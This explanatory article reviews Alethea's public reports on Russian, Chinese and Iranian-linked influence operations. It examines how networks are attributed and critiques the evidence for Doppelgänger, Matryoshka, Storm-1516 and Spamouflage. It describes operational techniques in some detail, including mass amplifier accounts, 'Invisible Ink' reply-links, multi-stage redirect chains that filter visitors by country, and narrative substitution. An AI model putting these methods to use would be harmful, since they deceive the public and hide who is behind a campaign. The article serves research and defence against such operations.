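# Alethea's public reports on Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked influence operations

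## Alethea and how it identifies and attributes a network

Alethea is a private American company that looks for covert influence campaigns online and sells monitoring and advice to organisations that fear becoming a target. Between 2022 and 2026 it also published free reports on networks that it linked to Russia, China or Iran. These networks are influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway a public while hiding who is behind them. A typical one combines fake accounts posing as ordinary citizens with websites that imitate real news outlets. Attributing a network means claiming that a particular operator, company or state body is behind it, and this is usually the hardest part of the work.

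Lisa Kaplan founded Alethea in 2019. According to George Mason University's short biography, *Lisa Kaplan*, she had run the digital side of Senator Angus King's 2018 re-election campaign, where her job included spotting and answering disinformation, and had earlier worked as a PwC consultant to the State Department. Alethea's main product is Artemis, which the company's profile (Alethea, 2026) describes as software that scans mainstream platforms, fringe forums and niche communities for early signs of coordinated activity aimed at a brand, an executive, an industry or an event. A newer version, on sale since September 2026, automates much of the work of getting hostile content removed.

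Alethea's sales pitch is mostly about corporate risk. In its published interview about Artemis, the company lists threats to the safety of executives and staff, to brand and market reputation, and to business continuity. Kaplan told Fortune (2023) that "disinformation is the new malware", a few months after the company raised $10 million from the investment firm Ballistic Ventures. Fortune described Alethea's customers as companies and nonprofits. The US Air Force has also paid for its work. The National Pulse, a partisan right-wing site, quotes a company press release about a small research contract to help the Air Force detect disinformation.

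In the same article, Nina Jankowicz, whom Alethea hired in 2021 to lead its public research, says the research is meant to "educate the public" about the effects of disinformation. The reports are also advertising, because a finding that a newspaper picks up shows potential customers what Artemis can do. A firm that sells protection also does better when the threat looks large. These incentives do not make a finding false, but readers usually cannot rerun the analysis because Alethea does not release the full data.

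### How an investigation runs

Companies, universities and newsrooms use similar methods to investigate these networks. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), written for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga and its Ukrainian counterpart, describes these methods in detail. It sorts evidence into three kinds: technical (traces such as domain records and IP addresses), behavioural (how the accounts act) and contextual (what they post, when, and who benefits).

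An investigation usually starts when a monitoring tool flags a phrase that has suddenly become widespread, or when an analyst notices a handful of accounts with stock photographs and little posting history, all pushing the same story. These signs justify only suspicion, because many real people also have little posting history and push one story.

The analyst then checks whether the accounts were created in the same week, post and fall silent at the same times, or use the same picture or the same sentence with the same typing error. Smith and colleagues give particular weight to short intervals. If several channels carry identical wording within minutes of each other, the same operator is probably behind them. On its own, each clue can have an innocent explanation. Supporters of a cause copy slogans from one another, and a news event brings a wave of new accounts. Posting hours that match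 a working day in Moscow or Beijing indicate only a time zone, which many unconnected people share. The clues are stronger evidence when several appear on the same accounts.

It also helps to separate fake accounts into seed accounts, which publish the original posts, and amplifier accounts, which only spread them. An analyst who finds one amplifier can trace the posts it shared back to the seed accounts, then look at who else shared those posts to find more amplifiers. A few accounts can lead to hundreds this way. The search also picks up real users who happened to share the same post, so each new account needs its own check.

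If the accounts link to a website, the analyst can look beyond the platform and check who registered the domain, when, through which registrar, and which servers host it. Smith and colleagues give the example of fondfbr.ru, whose registration record names the Foundation for Combating Repression, a Russian organisation with reported ties to the network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. More often the name is missing and the analyst has to look for patterns, such as ten sites registered on one day through one registrar, or several sites that share an advertising identifier and so perhaps a bank account. Shared hosting is weaker evidence than it looks, since a cheap provider may put many unrelated customers on one IP address. Smith and colleagues therefore advise measuring such indicators across clusters of sites.

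Finally, the analyst compares the network with operations that others have already exposed, such as Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for cloned news sites, or Spamouflage, a Chinese state-linked operation that uses masses of low-quality accounts. DISARM, a catalogue of roughly 391 behaviours, helps researchers describe different campaigns in the same terms. Similar methods suggest a link, but shared infrastructure, such as a redirect through a server that the older operation also used, is much stronger evidence, because anyone can copy methods from a published report, while few people can use someone else's server.

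A match also carries over any weakness in the earlier attribution. If the first report tied an operation to a state on weak evidence, later reports that match new accounts to that operation do not strengthen the tie, no matter how many there are. Smith and colleagues therefore ask analysts to judge how far they can trust an attribution they inherit.

### Coordination, membership and direction

A sentence such as "a Russian network of fake accounts" packs together claims that need different evidence.

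The claim of coordination is that the accounts work together while misleading others about who runs them, which Meta and others call coordinated inauthentic behavior. Analysts can often establish this from public data. The claim of membership is that the accounts belong to a known operation. To support it, analysts need to find a distinctive feature, preferably a technical one, that the accounts share with that operation. The claim of direction is that a particular state body runs the operation or gives it orders. Analysts can almost never establish this from posts. They need evidence such as contracts, payments, internal documents, intercepted messages, or testimony from people who did the work.

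Smith and colleagues distinguish four levels of attribution. The first identifies only the country where the operators are located, the second identifies people associated with an organisation, the third shows that the organisation acted for a government, and the fourth names the individuals and the authority they worked under. Smith and colleagues also recommend standard terms for the degree of state involvement, including "state-encouraged", "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated". The phrase "state-linked", common in press coverage, could mean any of these.

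Of the evidence used to attribute a network to a state, readers most often overrate agreement with that state's views. Smith and colleagues count similarity to a government's public positions as contextual evidence, but people repeat a government's line for many reasons, including conviction and money. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen coordinated YouTube channels that published invented war news, using synthetic presenters and scripts written by language models. One video, on January 2, 2026, falsely reported that a Russian attack had destroyed the Ukrainian port of Mykolaiv. Although the story made the Russian military look strong, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, presents the network as a business that farms views. A post that departs from Moscow's official line may still come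 from Moscow, because Russian state outlets give different audiences different and sometimes contradictory versions of events.

### Confidence levels

Analysts rate their confidence in a judgment, usually as low, moderate or high, based on the quality and amount of the evidence. The rating is not a measured probability. Independent proof of who ran a network seldom surfaces, so the accuracy of these judgments can rarely be measured.

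Likelihood is separate from confidence. The British government's yardstick, which Smith and colleagues cite, defines "unlikely" as a 25 to 35 percent chance and "highly likely" as 80 to 90 percent. A weather service with long records can put the chance of rain at 30 percent and have high confidence in that figure. Someone whose only evidence is an anonymous tip may think a claim highly likely but should still report low confidence.

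A confidence level applies only to the claim it is attached to, so high confidence that accounts are coordinated doesn't support the claim that an intelligence service directs them. Analysts can also have high confidence in a broad claim. In their worked example, a campaign about corruption in Ukraine, Smith and colleagues conclude with high confidence that the operation was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia, a range that covers quite different relationships between the operators and the Kremlin.

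### What platforms, AI companies and governments can see

An outside firm works from what any user could see and whatever data it can buy. Platforms tightened access for outside researchers in 2024 and 2025, so less data is available. X and Meta have logs of IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts, according to Renée DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. If one phone logs in to forty accounts that claim to belong to different Americans, a platform can quickly establish that they are coordinated. DiResta, who spent years at the Stanford Internet Observatory analysing networks that platforms had removed, cautions that such signals could give Twitter confidence that a network operated from China without showing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

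OpenAI has different evidence because it holds the requests that operators type into ChatGPT, which may include drafts, translations and plans for posts on several platforms. DiResta recounts that in June 2026 OpenAI linked one network to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients. This link comes closer to showing that a government directed the network than login records usually do.

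Takedowns, the removal of accounts, pages or domains, follow the same boundaries. Alethea can send a platform a list of accounts, and it sells software to prepare such requests, but the platform checks the list against its own logs and rules and decides what to remove. Each company can act only on its own service. Meta's removals don't affect the same operator's accounts on X, where DiResta's team found dozens of accounts that Meta had identified still active, 81 of them linked to China. OpenAI can close an operator's ChatGPT account, but the operator may then switch to another model.

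A takedown shows only that a platform found a breach of its rules, often a rule against fake accounts that applies no matter who runs them. Platforms rarely publish the technical data behind an attribution, so outsiders have to trust the platform much as they trust Alethea. Attributions were once easier to check. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 had no likes. Without the data, the public would have known only that six foreign networks had targeted an American election.

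Governments can compel disclosure and intercept communications, which gives them access to bank records and e-mails. They can also seize domains, impose sanctions and bring charges. In September 2024 US prosecutors alleged that two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had covertly funded the American company Tenet Media (Czopek, 2024, *The DOJ says a US media company promoted ‘Russian interests.’*). The Justice Department's indictment describes a one-page profile of an invented financier, "Eduard Grigoriann", which a second invented person supplied to one of the company's founders to reassure a commentator about the money. The commentator then made about 130 videos. Watching the videos would not have revealed the profile. Governments also have reasons to stay silent, above all to protect sources, and they have their own interests in whom they accuse.

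### TheSoul Publishing: Russian ownership without proof of state direction

In Alethea's first year, Kaplan faced the problem of establishing who directs a network. Kaplan's article for the national-security site Lawfare, *The Biggest Social Media Operation You've Never Heard Of* (2019), examined TheSoul Publishing, which runs the YouTube channels 5-Minute Crafts and Bright Side. In November 2019, the company ranked third among entertainment groups on YouTube by views and subscribers, behind Disney and WarnerMedia. Russian nationals ran it from Cyprus. Its chief operating officer later told Cyprus Mail that the business had opened its first offices in Kazan, Russia, in 2003 (*An interview with TheSoul Publishing COO Arthur Mamedov*).

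Using only public material and interviews, Kaplan found political content alongside TheSoul's craft videos. In 2018 TheSoul paid in rubles for a small number of Facebook advertisements on political issues, aimed at Americans. One celebrated how little Donald Trump earned as president, according to a summary by the First Amendment Coalition, an American free-speech group. A few of TheSoul's history videos also had a pro-Russian slant. One said that Ukraine is part of Russia, and another gave a sanitised account of Stalin's rule.

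These facts fit equally well with a propaganda outlet or a content mill with Russian owners, a Russian bank account and writers who had learned their history in Russian schools. Kaplan opened the article by admitting to being "still honestly not sure" what the company was. But Alethea, on its own page about the article, calls TheSoul "a Russian-backed social media operation", which most readers will take to mean backed by the Russian state, and the television host Rachel Maddow compared the videos to Russia's interference in the 2016 election.

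TheSoul replied on December 25, 2019, a week after publication. It apologised for "historically questionable" videos, removed them, said it would make no more history videos, and denied ever having worked with any government. The denial is less useful evidence than the later record, because a company under state direction would have issued it too. YouTube left the main channels up, and 5-Minute Crafts grew from 62.8 million subscribers to 69.2 million in under a year. On election day in November 2020, Vice's *Viral Russian YouTube Channel Not a PsyOp, Just Good at Making Videos* reported that the company's channels seemed to have done nothing political before the vote, and that nobody had published compelling evidence of an attempt to sway opinion. Vice's explanation for the channels was advertising revenue, which Kaplan had already put at tens of millions of dollars.

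Company records can sometimes provide the missing evidence of state ties. Maffick Media, a Berlin company whose Facebook pages carried political videos for young Americans, also admitted no Russian connection. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Pick a Damn Country, America!* used German press reports and corporate filings to trace it to Kremlin-controlled media, finding that a subsidiary of RT held the majority of its shares. In December 2021, Maffick Media's American successor, Maffick LLC, registered in Washington as a foreign agent financed by RT's parent organisation.

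## Russian operations: Doppelgänger in 2024 and 2026, and related networks

Doppelgänger publishes invented articles on cloned news sites. According to Recorded Future (2023), a threat-intelligence company, the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed the operation in September 2022 and traced its activity back to that May. By November 2023, EU DisinfoLab had found it in the United States and seven European countries, most often France and Germany. The cloned sites have no regular readers, so the operators use fake social media accounts to send people to them.

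In March 2024, Alethea's *Writing with Invisible Ink* described 5,314 such accounts on X and 81 websites. Alethea found 2,129 of the accounts first and 3,185 later, and nearly all of the detailed figures come from the first batch. In another passage, Alethea puts the second batch at 2,260 and doesn't explain the difference.

### Invisible Ink and the redirect chain

Only 258 accounts in the first batch published original posts on their own profiles. These seed accounts usually posted once or twice, often in the first person, in the voice of a worried American or German. Amplifier accounts spread the posts by replying to strangers with only a link to a seed post. X displays such a reply as a quote-post, counts it as a repost, and notifies the stranger.

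Alethea named the technique Invisible Ink because researchers collect data from X by searching for keywords or accounts, and an amplifier's reply contains no keywords. A search for the seed post's wording finds that post but none of its thousands of copies. To find the copies, an analyst must already have the seed post's exact address or the amplifier's username.

The links in the seed posts had a disguise of their own, a chain of four stages:

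1. The seed account posts a link to a throwaway domain.
2. That domain forwards the reader to a landing page, on a domain that the operators had bought second-hand or possibly hijacked.
3. The landing page sends data about the visit to a third server, the redirect handler, which returns the address of the final site.
4. The reader arrives at a cloned or invented news site.

X sees only the first domain, which the operators can replace cheaply if X blocks it. The chain also filters visitors by country. Readers in France, Germany, Britain or the United States reached the fake article, while those in places such as Mexico or Hong Kong reached only the landing page.

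There is strong evidence that one operator controlled the accounts. Of the 2,087 accounts in the first batch that were still active, 1,845 (88 percent) had been created together in groups of at least 25, and 545 were created within a single 24-hour period in November 2023. On January 25, 2024, three identical Ukrainian-language posts appeared in the same minute. Reposts began 71 minutes later and reached 8,881 within about a day. Most of the English-language seed accounts had no followers, yet their posts consistently received about 1,300 or 2,600 reposts.

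Alethea found no noteworthy engagement from real users. Those English posts had a little over 5,000 views each, or roughly two to four views per repost. X had already restricted 2,004 of the 2,087 active accounts, so users had to click through a warning to see their posts. It also regularly suspended amplifiers, but this had limited effect because the seed posts stayed up with their inflated repost counts and the operators could make new amplifiers in bulk.

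The evidence for a tie to Doppelgänger is also good. One link led to Election Watch, a fake news site that Recorded Future had already attributed to the operation, and three other domains in the redirect chains were also on its list.

### The claim about the GRU

Alethea went further and assessed that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was likely using Doppelgänger for its own operations. But its wording is inconsistent. In one place it describes the network as "likely affiliated with or otherwise working to promote" GRU content, which could mean only that the network promotes the agency's articles, a much looser relationship than taking its orders. Elsewhere Alethea drops the "likely" and credits the GRU with the network's growing sophistication.

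The main evidence is that accounts in the network posted links to Observateur Continental and EuroBRICS, two of the 81 sites. Both have covert ties to InfoRos, a Russian news agency that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2021 and described as under GRU control. The links show that the network spread GRU-connected material, but anyone can link to a public website. When the network linked to a site in the American Natural News family, Alethea judged with moderate confidence that the operators had simply come across an article that suited them. That would also explain the links to Observateur Continental and EuroBRICS.

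Better evidence is that one Doppelgänger domain previously redirected visitors to Observateur Continental, which normally only the person who controls a domain can set up. Alethea gives no date for the redirect and no evidence that the same people held the domain at the time. This is a serious gap because the operation buys used domains, so a previous owner could have set up the redirect.

Two of the cloned sites, imitating France's Le Point and Israel's Walla, also used 1337 Services, a domain-registration service that the GRU's hacking group APT28 has used. The service belongs to Njalla, which registers domains for customers who want to stay anonymous. Many unrelated people want anonymity, so the overlap is almost no evidence of a link to APT28.

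In July 2023 the European Union sanctioned InfoRos over a campaign called Recent Reliable News, which Recorded Future counts as part of Doppelgänger. This decision is more telling and suggests that a GRU-linked company had some part in the wider operation, though it doesn't show who ran the accounts on X. European governments may have had intelligence that Alethea lacked.

Alethea also writes that Structura, one of the two Russian firms behind Doppelgänger, is a subsidiary of the state defence conglomerate Rostec. It cites no source, and the claim looks wrong. When the US Treasury sanctioned Structura on March 20, 2024, a week before Alethea's report, it named Nikolai Tupikin as the firm's chief executive and owner. Even if Rostec did own Structura, that would not put the GRU in charge, because Rostec is an arms company.

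The hosting doesn't settle the matter either, because a host doesn't necessarily direct its customers. Many of the posted links ran through one IP address belonging to TNSecurity, a company registered in London under the name of a supposed 19-year-old Latvian of whom Alethea found almost no other trace. Alethea had high confidence that Russian entities controlled the address. The German newsroom Correctiv later investigated TNSecurity independently as a host for Doppelgänger.

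This evidence supports the claim that Doppelgänger's accounts sometimes carried GRU-connected material, but not the claim that the GRU ran them. Alethea (2024) still opened its press release with the claim, and the Institute for Public Relations, a research body for that profession, repeated it in a summary without discussing the evidence.

### The 2024 affidavit and the takedowns

On September 4, 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 domains used by Doppelgänger. In an affidavit unsealed that day, the FBI alleged that three Russian organisations, the Social Design Agency (SDA), Structura and ANO Dialog, had run the operation under the "direction and control" of the Russian Presidential Administration, in particular its first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko. No court has tested these allegations at trial, but the affidavit describes internal documents from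 the operation, as noted in a press article that Alethea reposted. Alethea had no comparable documents for the GRU.

In February 2024, The Washington Post reported on leaked documents that tied Doppelgänger to the president's office. Alethea responded in its March report that this did not rule out the GRU, because the campaign "supports multiple lines of influence efforts by the Russian government". That is possible, since the SDA is a contractor and can have several clients. But the same argument would apply to any second client, so it does not strengthen the case for the GRU in particular.

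No public evidence indicates that Alethea's report led to the seizures, or to the sanctions that the US Treasury announced the same day against ten Russians and two entities. DFRLab's *the Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (2024) describes the sanctions. Earlier, in May 2024, two months after Alethea published its report, OpenAI reported closing ChatGPT accounts whose users had written comments for Doppelgänger in several languages, translated and edited its articles, and produced headlines. No public evidence connects the account closures to Alethea's report either.

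The seizures delayed the operators. Recorded Future (2025) found that after a takedown or seizure, the SDA typically tried to rebuild on new infrastructure within hours or days.

### The October 2026 network

On October 16, 2026, Alethea reported a new round of activity aimed at the American midterms of November 3, Israel's election of October 27 and France's presidential race in 2027. According to Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), more than 50 seed accounts, all created on September 6 and 7, posted once each in three waves between October 7 and 9. More than 1,000 amplifiers then spread the posts by Invisible Ink. The amplifiers Alethea sampled were all created within the same eight and a half hours on October 5, except for a few older accounts that the operator may have bought.

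The links again passed through a four-stage chain, in which 16 throwaway domains led through one landing page and one redirect server to three cloned sites imitating the Israeli outlet Walla and the French outlets Le Parisien and Le Point. The domains for the two French clones were registered seven seconds apart on May 12, 2025, and the one for the Walla clone 90 minutes later. Many seed posts carried the same picture as the fake article they linked to, a good sign that one team produced both.

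Alethea's figures for the amplifiers are mostly consistent. A thousand accounts each posting once every 14 minutes would make about 71 posts a minute, close to the 80 that Alethea reports. Alethea says this rate was enough to amplify a single seed post about every five seconds. But it measured the 80 a minute across 15 French seed posts, which, if spread evenly, is one amplification per post every 11 seconds. The five-second figure is right only if the accounts were amplifying six or seven posts at a time.

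The headline number of 150,000 quote-posts is an estimate. Only about 38,000 were still visible by October 10, and Alethea attributes the difference to suspensions by X. The estimate is plausible for a three-day campaign, since at 80 posts a minute the network would have needed about 31 hours to produce 150,000. However, outsiders can no longer count the missing posts. X made those suspensions before Alethea published, so the public report cannot have prompted them.

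Alethea has high confidence that this was Doppelgänger, run by the SDA and Structura. It bases this on four similarities of method: the amplification technique, the multi-stage redirects, the choice of outlets to clone, and the bulk registration of domains. Alethea had publicly described the amplification technique in 2024, and it concedes that commercial vendors sell parts of the package. In its attribution, it names no server or domain that the earlier operation also used, so the technical evidence linking the network to Doppelgänger is weaker than in 2024, when some of the domains were the same.

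In *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, Lyndell and Aronov (2026) used leaked files from the SDA to show that the firm had targeted Israel since at least early 2023, in a campaign that included fake Walla pages. The article came out in The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, six days after Alethea's report. The files make the SDA the obvious suspect for another Walla clone, but they don't identify who ran the October 2026 accounts.

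In the same passage, Alethea says the Presidential Administration directs Doppelgänger, citing the US government. It does not mention the GRU or say whether it still holds its 2024 assessment.

#### From Ukraine aid to Israel

In 2024 the accounts mostly posed as conservative voters who opposed aid to Ukraine. In 2026 many posed as Israelis and wrote in English that the Democrats had turned against Israel and that American support was collapsing. One fake Walla article claimed that 19 Democratic senators wanted sanctions over settlement construction. Ukraine remained a theme among the French accounts, which blamed cuts at home on President Macron's spending on defence and Ukraine.

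The shift Alethea describes is one of emphasis. Seed accounts in its 2024 report accused Democrats of an "anti-Israeli agenda", and a fake Walla page from 2023 that Lyndell and Aronov reproduce blamed American Democrats for left-wing protests in Israel. The Israeli audience may have become a higher priority. According to JISS, an Israeli security think tank, leaked documents indicate that officials chosen by the Kremlin told Doppelgänger's operators in June 2024 "not to touch Israel and Turkey". The 2026 network addressed Israelis and portrayed Turkey as an aggressor, so if the same people ran it, their instructions had changed.

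Alethea's statement that the operators held the cloned sites "in reserve for 17 months" doesn't fit well with other research. Yossi Hatoni (2026), in *נחשף* ("Exposed"), reported that the Israeli security company ClearSky had documented at least 76 fake articles on the same Walla clone between May and October 2026. Going by those dates, the site was in use months before the October waves. ClearSky also found fake accounts on X spreading the links. Its work supports the existence of the campaign but weakens the idea that the operators saved the sites for the final weeks before three elections.

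#### Chatbots, press coverage and the votes

Alethea warns that AI chatbots, "especially Grok", the one built into X, could cite the fake articles in answers about the elections. It bases this warning on Google having indexed some of them, at least 12 according to NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (2026). A chatbot that searches the web can find an indexed article but might not use it as a source. Alethea could have tested this by asking Grok about the stories, but its summary of the findings includes no such test. NEWSru.co.il reported that nobody had yet identified a case of an AI system citing the articles.

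Alethea's report prompted this press coverage. NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language Israeli news site, based its account on a summary of the report in the magazine Israel Defense. Such articles spread the findings without checking them, although this one did mention that real engagement was low. No public assessment of the network's effect on the Israeli or American vote is known to have appeared since. The latest evidence on its reach dates from October and suggests that the network's accounts mostly engaged with one another.

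### Matryoshka, Portal Kombat and Storm-1516

Alethea has also reported on three other Russian operations. Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload, makes fake videos in the style of well-known media and sends them to newsrooms and fact-checkers with requests to verify them. Alethea's *Stormkiller* describes 77 accounts on X that seemed to react to the September 2024 affidavit by blaming Ukraine. One video with Microsoft branding claimed that Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, now considered Matryoshka a Ukrainian project. At least 76 accounts reposted it within a minute, and Higgins called it a fake. Alethea linked the network to Matryoshka with only moderate confidence, based on similar content and behaviour. That level of confidence seems about right. The idea that the affidavit provoked the videos rests mainly on their timing. The network's 113 original posts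 drew about 15,000 likes, more than Alethea had seen in related operations, but X hides who likes a post, so nobody outside X could tell how many were real.

Portal Kombat, or the Pravda network, consists of hundreds of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Alethea's *How to Get Predictive with Online Insights* (2025) reported an "aggressive, multi-week campaign" by these sites against Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter. The articles claimed that Canada was about to cancel a $13 billion order and that the United States had built a remote "kill switch" into the planes. The attribution to the network is fairly easy to accept, since the articles Alethea reproduces appeared on the network's own sites. The claim of a campaign is harder to accept, because the F-35 was widely in the news that spring and sites that copy news in bulk would have carried such stories anyway. Alethea gives no count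 of the articles, no comparison with an ordinary month and no audience figures. It addresses the report to communications and security chiefs at defence companies, who are potential customers.

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for an operation that invents stories, supports them with staged videos and fake websites, and passes them to sympathetic influencers. It has since also planted stories about a data center in Armenia. Alethea's *AI Risk Management Platform Uncovers Russian Influence Operation* traces a false story from October 27, 2025, that President Zelensky had bought a Wyoming ranch for $79 million. A fake estate agent's website had been registered six days earlier, and the first account to post the video had spread Storm-1516 stories before. Despite the report's title, others exposed the hoax publicly first. Gnida Project, a small research account, identified it about two hours after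 the first post, and a BBC journalist followed about six hours later. Alethea credits these quick rebuttals with stopping the story from going viral. They may have helped, but Storm-1516 had already tried at least 13 stories about Zelensky's property deals, and this one may just have been less convincing. Users on X also asked the AI search tools Grok and Perplexity about the video, and both gave answers that cast doubt on it. This is only one hoax, but it is more direct evidence about chatbots than Alethea offered in its warning a year later.

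## Chinese operations: fake Americans on Twitter, Gab and Bluesky

Alethea's three main reports on Chinese activity all start from a comparison with Spamouflage, a sprawling operation that praises China's government and attacks its critics. Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019) first described it in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, a report for Graphika, which maps online networks. They found fake and hijacked accounts attacking the protesters on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook, and judged the network prolific but "low-impact". Margi Murphy explained in Bloomberg that the name comes from the accounts' use of spam on mundane subjects to camouflage their political messages. C. Shawn Eib later joined Alethea and wrote or co-wrote its 2022 and 2023 reports on China.

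In August 2023, Meta reported that it could for the first time connect the operation's activity across more than 50 apps and link it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement (*Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, 2023). Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts, according to figures from its quarterly threat report cited in The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign*. More than half a million people followed at least one of the Pages or Groups, according to Tech.co's *Meta Deletes Thousands of Facebook and Insta ‘Spamouflage’ Accounts*, but followers can be bought, and follower counts don't show that anyone read the posts.

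US prosecutors had charged 34 Chinese police officers earlier that year with harassing US residents, and alleged that a unit of the Ministry of Public Security ran a troll farm. The prosecutors did not name Spamouflage, but according to Murphy, Meta told journalists that it was the troll farm. This is much better evidence of state direction than Alethea has had for any network it identified itself.

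It doesn't automatically extend to every account researchers call Spamouflage, because the label isn't clearly defined. Recorded Future (2023) found only limited overlap between Graphika's Spamouflage and a similar Chinese network it tracks as Empire Dragon. In Alethea's 2022 report, Eib called Spamouflage "an under-defined, catch-all term" for pro-China operations on the major platforms.

### The 2022 Twitter accounts

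That report, published in October 2022, described at least 165 Twitter accounts that posed as Americans before the November midterm elections. Of these, 46 supported President Biden and the Democrats, 18 were consistently conservative, and at least 99 attacked both parties. One of them accused the Justice Department of trying to jail Donald Trump, then two weeks later denounced Republicans who had voted against certifying the 2020 election. The operators stole much of their text. One account posted a New York congressional candidate's tweet as its own the next day, and another copied a notice about a drunk-driving accident from an account that covers traffic in Kokomo, Indiana.

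The accounts were almost certainly coordinated. The operators created 157 of the 165 accounts between 13:00 and 17:00 UTC on December 6, 2021. In every tweet where the accounts meant to write "republic", they misspelled it as "repbulic" at least once. Such a consistent error suggests that the same people or software handled all the text, although people can copy typing errors from one another. On May 10, 2022, 18 of the accounts retweeted the same post about American surveillance of undersea cables within 69 minutes, along with 118 accounts that Eib had not reviewed, so the network probably had more than 165 accounts.

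None of this evidence identifies a country. The operators created the accounts between 9 p.m. and 1 a.m. Beijing time, well outside normal office hours. Eib saw resemblances to Spamouflage, such as political posts mixed with gardening tips and Korean pop music, criticism of the US National Security Agency, and praise for China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. But Alethea declined to attribute the accounts to China.

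On September 27, 2022, Meta had announced its first takedown of a Chinese network focused on American domestic politics, which it did not call Spamouflage. Eib found several similarities between that network and Alethea's. Accounts in one of Meta's clusters claimed to be in Florida, Texas and California, and one third of Alethea's accounts claimed Florida or Texas. This is weak evidence, since those are the three most populous states. Both networks also paired male photographs with female names, a more unusual trait found in 28 percent of Alethea's accounts, and they started within about a month of each other. However, Meta can see where its users log in, and Alethea had no comparable data for Twitter.

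Alethea reported the accounts to Twitter, which acted against them under its rules on platform manipulation and spam. More than 75 percent of the accounts had received no engagement from real users, and Eib found no evidence of any effect on voters. Alethea mentions press coverage of its next report but not of this one.

A year later Alethea was less cautious. *Spamou-Gabbing*, by Eib and Conlon, reproduces posts from two of the 2022 accounts and captions both, without qualification, as earlier Spamouflage activity. In the main text they write only that Alethea had suspected a branch of the operation was responsible, and in an online summary they call this "likely". They give no new evidence for any of these versions. Meta's August 2023 findings may have persuaded them, but they don't cite those findings for the Twitter accounts. Alethea's 2026 report does cite the security company Mandiant,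 which documented Spamouflage impersonating American voters around the 2022 midterms. That makes the attribution more plausible but doesn't show that Spamouflage ran these particular accounts, so the 2022 wording is still the best supported.

### Gab in 2023

The 2023 report is mainly about 114 accounts on Gab, an American social network with few rules and a mostly right-wing audience. Alethea linked them to Spamouflage with high confidence. At least 34 of them attacked Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group based in Spain that had published a report on China's overseas "police stations" in September 2022. The operators began creating accounts in batches on October 26, the day Spanish-language media covered the group's findings.

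Eib and Conlon give the number of posts as 5,190 in one place and 5,910 in another, probably because they swapped two digits. The error does not affect their conclusions. With either total, the operators published more than half of the posts on November 16 and 17, 2022, and no post received a like or other reaction. Fifty-nine posts drew replies, all from other accounts in the network. Many posts appeared on the hour or half hour, which suggests automation. Posting peaked at 9 a.m. and midnight Beijing time, but this is weak evidence of when the operators worked, because software can post at any hour.

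Part of the attribution rests on at least one Gab post criticising American hegemony, which used exactly the same text as a Spamouflage post reproduced in Meta's August 2023 report. (Eib and Conlon place Meta's example on Quora in their text and on Facebook in a caption.) If the wording had appeared nowhere else, the match would be good evidence that both accounts drew on a private source. It would be much weaker evidence if both could have copied a public document, because unpaid supporters of Beijing can copy text from a government website just as police employees can.

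The Gab text that matches Meta's example may have come from a public source. Eib and Conlon traced another Gab post, which blamed the United States for refugee crises, to a document on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website. They don't say whether they looked for a public source for the matching text.

The choice of targets is better evidence. Some accounts attacked Yan Zhihua, a retired history teacher who had written that the Chinese government undercounted deaths in the Great Famine. Their cartoons were similar in style to ones Clemson University researchers had already linked to Spamouflage. Few people outside an organised campaign would put this much effort into attacking a retired teacher. The attribution is probably right, although "high confidence" is generous for a case based on content and behaviour, with no shared server or login data.

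Alethea suggested that the operators were avoiding moderation on larger platforms, answering anti-Beijing Chinese exiles, or testing their appeal to right-wing Americans before the 2024 election. Avoiding moderation seems the most likely. According to Freedom House, Meta also thought that Spamouflage might have moved to smaller platforms because larger ones kept removing it. The posts were poorly suited to winning over Gab's users, since some condemned the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.

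Volz and Needleman wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the findings showed Chinese disinformation was "more extensive than previously known". That is fair if it refers to the number of platforms, but the Gab accounts had reached almost nobody. Bloomberg also quoted Eib on the accounts. Alethea mentions no action by Gab.

### Pharmaflage and narrative substitution

Alethea's *Pharmaflage* (2026) describes a campaign about fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind many American overdose deaths. Between January and May 2026, accounts on X, Bluesky, Medium, Blogspot and YouTube blamed the crisis on American drug companies, a corrupt political system, and India, which they accused of supplying most of the drug's precursor chemicals. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing on May 14 and 15, while Washington was using tariffs to press China over fentanyl.

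Alethea began with 34 X accounts that had published 40 posts. X suspended most of them before the report came out. Alethea then searched for similar images and found three more X accounts with 253 posts.

It calls the method narrative substitution. Denying an accusation also reminds readers of it, so the operators instead told a complete story of the crisis in which China hardly appeared. The word "China" occurs only five times in the 253 posts, each time in a claim that the country is wrongly blamed. The story is partly true, since Purdue Pharma did market the painkiller OxyContin deceptively and pleaded guilty in 2020. But the claim that 80 percent of precursors come from India matches no published US government estimate.

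Alethea does not compare the figure of five in 253 with how often ordinary Americans mention China when they post about fentanyl, and someone writing about Purdue has little reason to mention it. The count also leaves out the Medium essays, one of which complained that Washington shifts the blame onto China, while another praised Chinese governance as a model. Narrative substitution therefore describes the posts on X better than the campaign as a whole.

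The same theme had appeared in earlier research. *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (February 2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, described more than 330 accounts. The largest cluster, of 151 accounts, targeted Americans, and some of its posts blamed Trump for the fentanyl crisis and absolved China.

### How strong are the Pharmaflage clues?

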